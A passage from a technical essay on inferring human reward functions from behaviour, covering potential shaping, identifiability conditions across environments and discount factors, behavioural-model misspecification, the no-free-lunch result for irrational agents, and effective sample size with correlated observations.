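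The reward functions in the table are interchangeable as long as nothing changes, because the differences between them cancel over time. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state, changes the discounted total by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every term except the first appears twice with opposite signs, so the total shifts by an amount that depends only on the starting state, which the person can't change. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described this transformation, now called *potential shaping*, in 1999.

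### Why noisy behaviour reveals more than optimal behaviour

Suppose instead that the person makes no errors, always working late when rested and going home when tired. The observer then learns only that the immediate advantage of working late is at least $0.9D$ on rested days and at most $0.9D$ on tired days. The advantage is therefore at least as large on rested days as on tired days, but the observer can't tell how much larger. With noisy choices, the difference between the two advantages is exactly 2 in every row of the table.

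In the case with 10 states and 4 actions, the 30 equations become 30 inequalities if the person always chooses an optimal action. A reward of zero for everything satisfies all of them, because every action is then optimal. So does a reward of 1 for each action the person takes and 0 for every other action. As with single choices, the extra information in noisy behaviour depends on the assumed shape and size of the noise.

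### Two discount factors or two environments

To separate immediate rewards from the value of the future, the observer needs behaviour from a situation in which the future matters differently. Suppose a second person has the same reward function and the same noise but a discount factor of 0.5. Each row of the previous table now makes a different prediction:

| $D$ for the first person | Second person works late when rested | Second person works late when tired |
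|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% |
| 1 | 79% | 34% |
| 2 | 84% | 41% |

If the observer sees 84% and 41%, they can solve for $D$. Let $D'$ be the value of being rested rather than tired for the second person. The immediate advantage of working late on a rested day must be the same for both people, so $1 + 0.9D = 1.65 + 0.5D'$. The reward for going home when rested, minus the reward for going home when tired, must also be the same for both, so $D - 1 = D' - 1.29$. The solution is $D = 2$ and $D' = 2.29$.

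A change of environment can work in place of a change of discount factor. If the second person always wakes up rested, their choices have no effect on the future, so the log-odds of working late equal its immediate advantage. Cao and colleagues prove that, in general, two records determine the reward function up to a constant if the two decision problems are *value-distinguishing*. This means that only constant shifts in the state values would alter both people's inferred rewards in the same way.

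Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this condition into a test that a computer can run. Let $T^i_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$, and let $n$ be the number of states and $k$ the number of actions. The reward function is identified up to a constant if and only if

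$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2n-1.$$

The matrix has a column for each person's value of each state. It can't have full rank $2n$, because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour. For the two people with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 & 1 & -0.5\\ 0 & 0.1 & 0 & 0.5\\ 0.1 & 0 & 0.5 & 0\\ -0.9 & 1 & -0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

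The top two rows are for working late and the bottom two for going home. The rank is 3, which is $2 \times 2 - 1$, so the matrix passes the test. If both people had a discount factor of 0.9, the right half of the matrix would copy the left half and the rank would be only 2, so observing a second person with the same discount factor in the same environment does not help identify the utility function.

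Most environments without special structure seem to meet the rank condition. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was always the required 35. They also tested a grid of 100 squares on which moves sometimes end on an unintended square. Changing how often this happened, or changing only the discount factor, was enough to identify the reward.

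The test requires the observer to know the transition probabilities, and small errors in estimating them can make a matrix appear to pass when the true one fails. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter version, which requires the matrix's second-smallest singular value to exceed a multiple of the estimation error. This value measures how far the matrix is from failing. In the example, it is 0.33 with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, but only 0.04 with 0.9 and 0.85. Estimates of $D$ are also more sensitive to error when the discount factors are close, because solving for $D$ involves dividing by their difference. An error in the measured log-odds is multiplied by 2.5 in the first case and by 20 in the second.

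The assumption that two people have the same reward function is strong, since people who care less about the future may well differ in other ways. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person before and after their environment changes. This requires that the person's reward function stays the same and that the person has adapted to the change.

### Restricting the reward function

A restriction on the reward function can replace a second record. Economists often set the reward for one action to zero in every state. With 10 states, this adds 10 equations, which matches the number of undetermined quantities. If the reward for going home is zero in both states of the example, $D$ must be 1.

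This assumes that going home is equally pleasant whether the person is rested or tired, so it does more than set a zero point for utility. If the true value of $D$ is 2, the assumption is false and the observer gets both immediate advantages wrong, even though the fit to the record is still perfect. The error would appear only in a new situation, for instance if the person always woke up rested and then worked late 94% of the time, not 87%.

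Another restriction is that the reward depends only on the state, not on the action. In the example, working late would then have no immediate advantage in either state, so $1 + 0.9D$ and $-1 + 0.9D$ would both have to be zero. No value of $D$ achieves this, so the restriction is inconsistent with the record. Cao and colleagues show that when such a reward fits, it is unique up to a constant if the actions differ enough in where they lead. Rolland and colleagues note that two discount factors in one environment are enough under the same condition.

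A known deadline also helps. Suppose the person's job ends on Friday and being rested makes no difference on Saturday. On Friday they have no reason to go home for the sake of the next day, so their choices reveal the immediate advantage of working late. If $D = 2$ earlier in a long job, they work late on 94% of Fridays when they are rested and 69% when they are tired. Cao and colleagues prove that a deadline identifies a reward function that is the same at every step, provided that the observer knows the value of ending in each state, every state can occur at a common time before the deadline, and different sequences of actions divide the time between states in enough different ways. The observer needs many short records, because each contains only one last day.

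### Rewards built from several features

If the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, the observer has to learn only $d$ weights instead of a separate reward for every state and action. Rolland and colleagues extend their test to this case by adding a column for each feature. The required rank is $2n + d - 1$ if some combination of the features is constant, and $2n + d$ if none is. If none is, the additive constant is determined too, because adding a constant to the reward would mean it was no longer a weighted sum of the features.

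In the example, suppose the features are a constant, working late, and working late while tired. The required rank is then $4 + 3 - 1 = 6$. The matrix has this rank even if the two people have the same discount factor and environment, because these features make going home equally good in both states. The weights are 1.9 for working late and an extra −2 for doing so while tired. Identification depends entirely on the choice of features, so passing the test doesn't show that the features are right.

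Features are especially useful when the state includes an *exogenous* variable, one whose changes depend only on its own past, such as the weather. Adding a bonus for sunny days to the reward function doesn't change anyone's behaviour, because nobody's actions affect how many sunny days there are. Rolland and colleagues prove that when such a variable exists, no number of people or environments is enough to identify an unrestricted reward function, even up to a constant. We can still learn from a person's choices whether they prefer the beach to the cinema when the sun is out, but not how much they like sunshine itself.

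Rolland and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of business investment. A firm's state consists of its capital and its productivity, and productivity rises and falls regardless of what the firm does. With 20 levels of each, there are 400 states. Observing two firms, one with more volatile productivity than the other, gives a matrix of rank 552, below the required 799. The reward is the firm's output, plus the capital it has left after wear and tear, minus what it invests. When the observer knows these three features but not their weights, the rank is 803, which equals $2 \times 400 + 3$, so the reward is identified exactly.

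### What each behavioural model leaves undetermined

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out what remains undetermined under the three behavioural models that researchers use most often. One assumes that the person always acts optimally. The other two assume noisy choices. A *Boltzmann-rational* person values the future as if they would make no more mistakes, whereas a person who maximises *causal entropy*, as in the model of Cao and colleagues, allows for their own future noise. The second person might take a direct train rather than a slightly faster route with several connections, because they know they might miss a connection.

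Skalse and Abate also let the reward depend on the state that follows an action, which adds an ambiguity they call *S′-redistribution*. Suppose a bus is on time half the time, and a commuter's choices show that taking it is worth 4 on average. The commuter may value an on-time ride at 8 and a late one at 0, or value both at 4. The average is the same in both cases, so the commuter behaves the same way.

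| Behavioural model | Changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same | What the data determine in the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Maximal causal entropy | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Optimal | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Only which policies are optimal |

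If an agent will act in the environment where it learned, the ambiguity under the two noisy models doesn't matter, because every reward function that fits the data ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward function. The agent can therefore compare even policies that are far from optimal. Under the optimal model, it can find an optimal policy but generally can't tell which of two inferior policies is worse. To find every optimal policy, it needs data that show all the actions that tie for best. These results assume that the behavioural model is correct.

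### When the environment changes

The same ambiguity can matter a lot in a new environment. If the bus becomes punctual 75% of the time, taking it is worth 6 to a commuter who values punctuality and still 4 to one who doesn't. An agent that learned from the old record can't tell which value is right.

Skalse and Abate prove that, under all three models, after any change in transition probabilities, however small, some reward functions that fit the data have different optimal policies. In the new environment, the distance between compatible reward functions can reach the maximum possible on the measure they use. The bus example shows why. Values of 1,004 for an on-time ride and −996 for a late one also average 4. If punctuality rises from 50% to 51%, the average rises to 24, but if the two values are swapped, it falls to −16.

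The same thing happens when the discount factor changes. Potential shaping cancels exactly only at the observed person's discount factor. At any other discount factor, it leaves a remainder proportional to the size of $\Phi$, and $\Phi$ can be arbitrarily large. The only exception is an environment in which actions never affect the next state.

These worst-case results rely on extreme rewards. If an observer has good reason to think that every bus ride is worth between 0 and 10, a change of one percentage point in punctuality can change the average by at most 0.1. The bound has to come from outside the record, but it may be easier to defend than an exact form for the reward function.

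Records from several environments can also justify predictions in a new one without identifying the reward function. Rolland and colleagues show that records from two environments are enough for predictions in a third if and only if a record from the third would rule out none of the reward functions that fit the first two. They express this as another rank condition, which requires that adding the third environment to the matrix increase its rank by exactly $n$, just enough to determine the new state values.

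They tried this on a simulated grid where wind pushes the agent. The wind is exogenous, so the reward can't be identified. But records from four agents, each facing a different mix of winds, were enough to predict optimal behaviour under other mixes, and adding more agents didn't improve the predictions. They conjecture that the number needed depends on how many directions the wind can blow in. In the investment model, records from firms with volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04 were enough to predict behaviour at a volatility of 0.6. An agent that knows which changes it will face can therefore check whether its data cover them. The guarantee doesn't cover other kinds of changes, such as a device that lets the agent control the wind.

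### Learning attitudes to risk

All the models so far assume that people care only about the average total reward. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) drops this assumption. In its example, a person can choose between a certain €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. Someone who has already earned €1,000 may well gamble, while someone who has earned nothing may prefer the €50.

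Both people face the same decision in what looks like the same state, so an observer who leaves past earnings out of the state will see a mix of safe and risky choices and may mistake it for noise. Lazzati and Metelli instead assume that the person maximises the expected value of $U(\text{total reward})$, where $U$ is an increasing utility function that represents their attitude to risk. If $U$ is linear, the person cares only about the average total reward, as in the usual model.

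They take the reward as known and ask what behaviour reveals about $U$. If every action has a certain outcome, the person's choices reveal nothing about $U$, because the person picks the largest total whatever the shape of $U$. The same was true of the doctor whose tests always settled the diagnosis. When outcomes are uncertain, the choices are usually consistent with a range of utility functions. Suppose the gamble pays €150 half the time and nothing otherwise, and set $U(0) = 0$ and $U(150) = 1$. If a person with no money chooses a certain €50 over the gamble, we learn only that $U(50)$ is at least 0.5.

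The remaining ambiguity can lead to wrong predictions. When the chance of winning rises to 55%, the person should gamble if $U(50)$ is 0.52 but not if it is 0.58. Lazzati and Metelli prove that utility functions that explain behaviour equally well in one environment can predict different behaviour when the transition probabilities or the rewards change. Records from several environments reduce the ambiguity. If the same person gambles when the chance of winning is 60%, $U(50)$ must lie between 0.5 and 0.6.

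Lazzati and Metelli also give two algorithms for learning $U$ from limited data, prove guarantees on their efficiency, and test them in small, preliminary experiments. Their model assumes the person makes no errors, so a single error could rule out the true $U$. They leave open the harder problem of learning the reward function and the attitude to risk together.

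## Separating what people want from how they decide

The methods described so far mostly take the behavioural model as given. An observer who doesn't know it has to infer both what a person wants and how they decide from the same behaviour, and the inferred goal can depend heavily on the model. In an example from *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019), a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. If the observer assumes that the student plans well apart from random noise, the student seems to have wanted this outcome. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long tasks take would infer that the student probably wanted to finish on time. One who assumes the wrong bias, such as overvaluing the present, may conclude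 that the student enjoys writing at night.

### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the word *planner* for whatever turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of a person's skill, false beliefs and biases. Suppose someone always works late when rested and goes home when tired. At least three combinations of reward function and planner explain this:

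| What the person wants | How they decide |
|---|---|
| To work late when rested and go home when tired | They take the action with the highest reward |
| To go home when rested and work late when tired | They take the action with the lowest reward |
| Nothing in particular | They follow a fixed habit |

An agent should leave this person alone if they like the routine, but help them do the reverse if they hate it.

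Every reward function fits the observed policy, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *no-free-lunch* result. It holds even if the observer knows the policy perfectly. Observing behavior in a second environment, which could resolve the ambiguity between immediate and future rewards, doesn't help here because an unrestricted planner can respond to each environment in any way.

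The logit model has the same ambiguity. Weights of (3, 2) on income and free time with a sensitivity of 1 predict the same choice probabilities as weights of (−3, −2) with a sensitivity of −1. We ruled out the second explanation by assuming that sensitivity is positive, which choice frequencies cannot confirm.

Suppose an agent has to pick A or B for someone, and either A is worth 1 and B is worth −1, or the reverse. Picking either option risks a loss of 2 compared with the better choice. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no strategy can guarantee a lower one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result, in which an agent that knows nothing about the reward function can't guarantee a loss below half the largest possible one. Assigning probabilities to the candidate reward functions doesn't help by itself, as *Future directions for ambitious value learning*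 points out, because the agent then maximises their average. If a reward function and its negative are equally likely, that average is zero for every action.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and argue that choosing the simplest pair doesn't identify the true one.

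Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is a million bits long. Any planner and reward function that produce the policy must together take almost that many bits, because adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function gives a program for the policy. The habit explanation consists of the policy, a reward of zero and a short instruction to ignore the reward. If each extra instruction takes 100 bits, the habit explanation is at most 200 bits longer than the simplest possible explanation, and so is the explanation that gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does.

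The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify exactly how each bias works. For example, irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay for something, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures and even within one person. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence for their conjecture, which they don't prove, that a reasonable explanation contains much information that the policy doesn't.

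The argument about opposite rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds little to the length of any explanation, so a person's true reward function and its negative are about equally simple. Small differences in length can still matter, because a simplicity prior usually halves the probability for each extra bit, and a difference of 20 bits makes one explanation about a million times more likely than the other. But there is no reason to expect the true explanation to be the shorter one. Replacing "highest" with "lowest" and changing the signs of the rewards may not add any bits at all.

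Both arguments assume a reasonable programming language. The true explanation would be the simplest in a language designed to describe it with a single symbol, but the designer would already have to know it. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that preferring simple explanations still doesn't identify the true one when long computations are penalised. Measuring the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, because the habit explanation has the simplest possible reward function, and always taking the action with the highest immediate reward is a very simple planner.

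### Errors of a known kind

The no-free-lunch result assumes that the planner could be anything. If we know what kind of error a person makes, their behaviour can reveal how large it is.

Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but some of them take the $100 when the day comes rather than wait one more day for $110. With a constant discount factor this reversal can't happen, because a day's delay always reduces value by the same proportion. Under *hyperbolic discounting*, an amount that arrives in $t$ days is worth the amount divided by $1 + kt$. The person then prefers the $110 from a distance whatever $k$ is, but takes $100 today only if

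$$\frac{110}{1+k} < 100,$$

which means that $k$ is above 0.1. Two choices are therefore enough to detect the bias and put a lower bound on it, assuming that the value of money is proportional to the amount.

We can't tell from the two choices which was the mistake. An agent could arrange in advance for the person to receive the $110, or it could treat their wish for money today as what they really want. The person may also enjoy being paid on the spot.

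Researchers have developed methods for several restricted kinds of error. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) lists earlier methods that infer a person's reward function together with their false beliefs about how the environment works. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) addresses limited attention. It builds on a theory that people plan with simplified models of their surroundings. For example, a driver who passes close to a parked car may not mind the risk, or may not have noticed the car. If the same driver keeps well clear of parked cars whenever something draws attention to them, the second explanation becomes more likely.

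### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as deciding reasonably, and that observation alone can't supply them. People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

*Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggests a few assumptions that designers could build in, such as that regret is bad, or that what people say about their values should mostly agree with what they do. Using speech as evidence doesn't by itself avoid the no-free-lunch result, because speech is behaviour too. The statement "I wish I had gone home" is evidence of a mistake only if we assume that people usually report their wishes honestly.

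One reader of the essay doubted that there was any relevant difference between a business owner who maximises profit and one who wants to avoid profit but is so bad at it that he makes the same choices. The author replied that we have strong reasons to expect people to pursue what they want. The difference also matters in practice, because a competent assistant would raise the first owner's profit and lower the second's. Another reader suggested that we understand other people by simulating them with our own similar brains, and have more trouble when someone's brain works very differently. If so, an AI system wouldn't automatically share our assumptions about how people decide.

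A different approach is to look at how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently. She calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare cards. Perhaps she wants money and judges from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judges from his confidence that she will lose. These opposite goals both lead her to call. If we could read her decision procedure, we would see whether it uses the cards or Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when her chance of winning is high or low. However, we would need to know that the part labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, which is hard to establish in a human brain.

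Armstrong has also tried to build a utility function from *partial preferences*, the limited comparisons people make in their heads. In his toy example, a robot sorts objects into bins. It rates the right bin 20 points above the wrong one, the right bin 12 points above the floor, and the floor 12 points above the wrong bin. These ratings are inconsistent, since 12 and 12 don't add up to 20. A compromise that gives more weight to stronger preferences puts the right bin about 10.5 points above the floor and the wrong bin about 10.5 below it. The robot also has preferences about its own preferences, which can weaken or remove some of the original ones. This method always produces an answer, but the answer too depends on normative assumptions about which comparisons to count and how to combine them.

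### Learning people's errors from tasks with known goals

If we know what someone is trying to do in one task, we can measure their errors there and correct for them elsewhere. Suppose someone plays a game only to win money, and pays up to £2 for a 10% chance of £10. They are treating the 10% chance as if it were 20%. Now suppose they pay up to £30 to avoid a 10% chance of missing a train. Without a correction, we would infer that missing the train costs them £300. If they make the same error about trains, the true figure is £150.

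The correction can fail in two ways. People may judge trains more accurately than games, in which case £300 was right. Or they may enjoy gambling, in which case they paid the extra pound for fun and not by mistake.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the whole planner from data. Their simulated people moved around small grids, aiming for good squares and avoiding bad ones, with some chance of slipping sideways at each step. Some underestimated the risk of slipping, some overestimated it, and others saw only nearby rewards or discounted hyperbolically. A neural network predicted each person's policy from the grid and a reward function.

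One version of the method first trained the network on grids with known rewards, then kept it fixed and adjusted the rewards on new grids until the network reproduced what the person did there. Another version had no known rewards, so it learned the network and the rewards together while pushing the network towards optimal behaviour. Without that push, the method could have concluded that the person was minimising the opposite reward. Both versions assume that people plan the same way in similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may use different shortcuts in different tasks.

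Learning the planner could give more accurate rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this reduced accuracy more than learning the biases improved it. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person was usually better. Better networks could change this, so the experiment doesn't show that biases can't be learned. Shah and colleagues recommend combining flexible learning with what we already know about human biases.

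### People who are still learning their own values

Even perfectly rational choices can fail to identify what people want. Suppose Ana and Ben both give income a weight of 3. Ben knows that his weight for free time is 2. Ana thinks hers is either 1 or 3, with equal probability. Both maximise expected utility, and Ana's average weight is 2, so they make the same choices. For example, they both accept three more units of income in exchange for four fewer units of free time, which has an expected gain of $9 - 8 = 1$.

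Suppose an agent has good evidence that Ana's true weight is 3. The trade would then leave her $12 - 9 = 3$ units worse off, so the agent should turn it down for her but accept it for Ben. It can't do this if it has learned only a single weight of 2 for each of them.

Offering information would distinguish Ana from Ben. If Ana could learn her weight before deciding, she would accept the trade when the weight is 1, gaining 5, and refuse it when the weight is 3. Her average gain would rise from 1 to 2.5, so she would give up as much as 1.5 units to find out, while Ben would give up nothing. This test works only if Ana can get and understand the information. If the question is a moral one that nobody around her can answer, her present choices may never show that she is unsure, though a detailed enough model of her mind might predict how she would respond to new arguments.

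Many methods that correct for human error also assume the person's policy stays the same over time, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out. Ana's policy would change as she learned, and an observer who pooled her earlier and later choices would mistake that change for noise.

### Which mistakes a behavioural model tolerates

Any practical behavioural model will be at least slightly wrong, so we need to know which mismatches are harmless. Skalse and Abate say that a model tolerates a mismatch if every reward function inferred from the person's actual behaviour is equivalent to the true one. The model must also be able to explain anything the person might do, and must identify the reward function well enough when the model is correct. They consider two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires the two reward functions to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to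 rank all policies the same way.

| Assumed model | Same optimal policies if and only if | Same ranking of policies if and only if |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | The person takes every action sometimes, and the best actions most often | Only the sensitivity is wrong |
| Maximal causal entropy | There is no simple description | Only the size of the noise is wrong |
| Optimal | Never | Never |

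The condition for the Boltzmann model is fairly weak. Suppose three options have values of 2, 1 and 0, and someone picks them 50%, 45% and 5% of the time. The logit formula gives inferred values of about 2.3, 2.2 and 0, which preserve the order of the options but not the distances between them. Now suppose an agent must choose between the middle option and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best option and a 40% chance of the worst. The gamble is worth 1.2 and the middle option 1, so the agent should gamble. But under the inferred values the gamble is worth about 1.4 and the middle option 2.2, so an agent that relies on them will wrongly choose the middle option.

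A wrong sensitivity does no harm because it only rescales the reward function, but systematic errors do. If students usually start their papers too late, for example, the most common action isn't the best one, so the Boltzmann model will get even the optimal policy wrong. The model that assumes people choose optimally fails under any mismatch with their actual behavior, because it treats every mistake as a preference.

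Skalse and Abate also ask when the inferred reward function is close to the true one, using a distance that runs from 0 to 1 and ignores harmless changes. They show that, for either noisy model, the error stays below a given small limit exactly when the person always acts as the model predicts for some reward function within that limit of the true one. A bias is therefore tolerable if it has the same effect as a small change in what the person wants.

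### When a small mismatch causes a large error

A model that is nearly right about behaviour can still be very wrong about rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that a model can avoid this only if very different reward functions always produce clearly different policies, and that no continuous behavioural model meets this condition. For example, someone who prefers A to B by 0.01 units of utility chooses A 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point is enough to mistake one preference for the other.

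As Skalse and Abate acknowledge, this proof depends on people whose preferences are all very weak. If we know that people prefer one option to the other by at least 1 unit, they choose a given option at least 73% or at most 27% of the time, and only an error of at least 23 percentage points could move that frequency to 50%.

The results about wrong discount factors and transition probabilities are more worrying. Under all three standard models, a tiny mistake in either can put the inferred reward function at least 0.5 away from the true one, which makes the two almost unrelated. This is again because potential shaping and S′-redistribution let people with very different rewards produce the same record, so the learner must be wrong about at least one of them.

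The size of the error depends on how much the states differ in value. Take the person with a discount factor of 0.9 who works late on 73% of rested days and 27% of tired days, and let $D$ again be the value of being rested rather than tired. Suppose the observer knows how much the person enjoys going home in each state but assumes a discount factor of 0.8. The table shows what the inferred reward function predicts when combined with the correct discount factor of 0.9.

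| $D$ | True advantage of working late, rested | Inferred advantage | Predicted share of rested days working late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 70% |
| 30 | 28 | 25 | 22% |

With $D = 2$ the prediction is close to the true 73%, but with $D = 30$ it is badly wrong. If the observer keeps using 0.8, the two errors cancel and the prediction is 73% in both cases. A good fit to the original record therefore does not show that the discount factor is right. The error appears only when the agent plans with a different discount factor or in a different environment. Records from a second environment can reveal the error if no single reward function fits both environments.

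Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they also start with a negative result. If actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, a person's true policy can have narrow spikes at exactly the angles in the data. These spikes barely change the policy as a whole, but can make the inferred reward parameters almost as wrong as possible. But a real person is unlikely to have a bias that matches the dataset so precisely.

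To rule out such cases, they assume that the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters $\theta$, with curvature of at least $c$. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most

$$\frac{2}{c} \times \text{the average KL divergence between the true and assumed policies.}$$

Suppose an offer raises someone's utility by 1, and they accept it 80% of the time rather than the 73% the logit model predicts. The observer infers a gain of 1.39, an error of 0.39. The divergence is 0.013 and the curvature is at least 0.16 over this range, so the bound on the error is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.013/0.16} \approx 0.40$. When choices are nearly certain, the curvature is close to zero, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

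The assumption is also harder to meet when utility has several components. A single choice between two options depends on only one combination of the weights, so the log-probability is flat in every other direction and $c$ is zero. The curvature can be positive only on average over many offers that satisfy the rank condition. Skalse and Abate add that the distance between two sets of parameters can be a poor measure of how differently an agent would behave under the two reward functions.

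### How large the errors are in experiments

Hong and colleagues tested their conclusion on small grids and on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. Small mismatches in the behavioural model didn't lead to large errors in the reward, either with simulated biases such as short-sightedness or with a bias derived from real people's play. These results are encouraging, but other biases could still cause large errors.

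In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated a range of biases from psychology and found that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, which shrink as the model improves. They also found that a biased person can be easier to learn from than a rational one, if the observer knows the bias. In one example, two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so an observer can't tell which one they prefer, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

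When designers can't avoid a mismatch, they may be able to choose a less harmful one. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) recommends doing so when the mismatch is a wrong assumption about people's options.

Simulated people make only the errors that researchers program into them, so tests with real people matter. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of work from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms for learning from preferences had been tested on people other than their authors. The 2026 paper collected ratings from human participants and trained five reward models for each. Unlike the simulated raters, people often gave different ratings to stretches of behaviour that earned about the same reward in the simulated environment. The paper interprets this as a sign that people have preferences that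 the environment's reward function leaves out, but the differences could also come from noise or bias. Asking people to rate the same behaviour again would help to identify the noise, but separating a bias from a preference would still require an assumption about what counts as a mistake.

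## Measuring uncertainty when observations are dependent

An observer who treats dependent answers as independent will be overconfident about quantities that the data identify, and a wider interval corrects this. Relying on a prior or a penalty can also make the observer confident about a quantity that the data don't identify. In that case, the observer needs different data or a defensible assumption, rather than a wider interval.

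### How many independent answers a dataset is worth

Suppose 1,000 people each answer 20 questions about similar trades, and the observer wants to know the average acceptance rate. Any two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, for instance because half the people accept 66% of the time and the other half 34%. Answers from different people are independent.

Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one answer, $n$ the number of answers per person and $\rho$ the correlation. The variance of the sum of one person's answers contains $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances:

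$$n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2 = n\sigma^2\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right].$$

If the answers were independent, the variance of their sum would be $n\sigma^2$. The survey statistician Leslie Kish named the factor in brackets the *design effect* in 1965. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent answers that would estimate the average equally well. Here the design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$, so 20,000 answers have an effective sample size of about 6,900.

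The standard error of the acceptance rate is therefore 0.6 percentage points. A formula that assumes independent answers gives 0.35, so a nominal 95% interval based on it would contain the true rate only about 75% of the time.

| People | Answers from each | Equivalent number of independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 6,900 |
| 100 | 200 | 960 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 200 |

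Asking the same people more questions eventually adds almost no information. As $n$ grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of people divided by $\rho$, so these 1,000 people can never provide more information than 10,000 independent answers. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out, for medical surveys, that if everyone in a group is identical, measuring more than one person adds nothing. Even a small correlation matters in a large group. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* calculates that a correlation of 0.01 within groups of 1,000 makes standard errors 3.3 times as large.

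The group can also be larger than one person. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200 under shared conditions and give one answer each. With a correlation of 0.1 within groups, their answers carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. The 0.1 is illustrative, since nobody has directly measured this correlation among such raters. If the shared conditions also shift everyone's answers in the same direction, a wider interval won't remove that bias.

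The effective sample size depends on what the observer wants to estimate. Suppose each of the 1,000 people answers ten questions about one offer and ten about another, again with a correlation of 0.1 between any two of a person's answers. A general readiness to accept raises a person's acceptance rate for both offers, so it cancels out of the difference between them. The variance of this difference is $1 - \rho = 0.9$ times the variance with independent answers, so the 20,000 answers are equivalent to about 22,200 independent ones. Ignoring the dependence therefore makes the interval for the average too narrow and the interval for the difference slightly too wide.

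### Counting the same evidence twice

An agent that updates probabilities makes the same mistake when it treats copies of one piece of evidence as independent. Suppose ten relatives tell an agent that Ana would give up some income for more free time. A relative with no other information would say this two-thirds of the time if it is true and one-third of the time if it is false, so each independent report doubles the odds. If the agent starts at even odds and all ten reports are independent, it should end at $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1. If all ten relatives are repeating an aunt's remark, it should end at only 2 to 1.

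Now suppose that each of the nine later relatives has a 50% chance of repeating the first. A later report agrees with the first with probability $\frac12 + \frac12 \times \frac23 = \frac56$ if the claim is true and $\frac12 + \frac12 \times \frac13 = \frac23$ if it is false. Each agreeing report therefore multiplies the odds by 1.25 instead of 2, and the ten reports give odds of about 15 to 1.

A logit model with one set of weights for everybody makes this mistake when each person answers many questions. One remedy is to give each person their own lasting tastes in the model. Twenty answers from one person then teach the observer a lot about that person but less about the population. A cruder remedy is to raise the likelihood to the power $1/2.9$, so that the 20,000 answers count as about 6,900. This gives about the right uncertainty for the average acceptance rate, but too much for a comparison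 between offers that everyone has seen.

### Beliefs about what the data don't identify

In the income and free-time example, unlimited one-for-one trades show that $w_1 - w_2 = 1$ but contain no information about $w_1 + w_2$. Suppose the observer's prior for the two weights is normal and independent, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 for each. The covariance between the sum and the difference is

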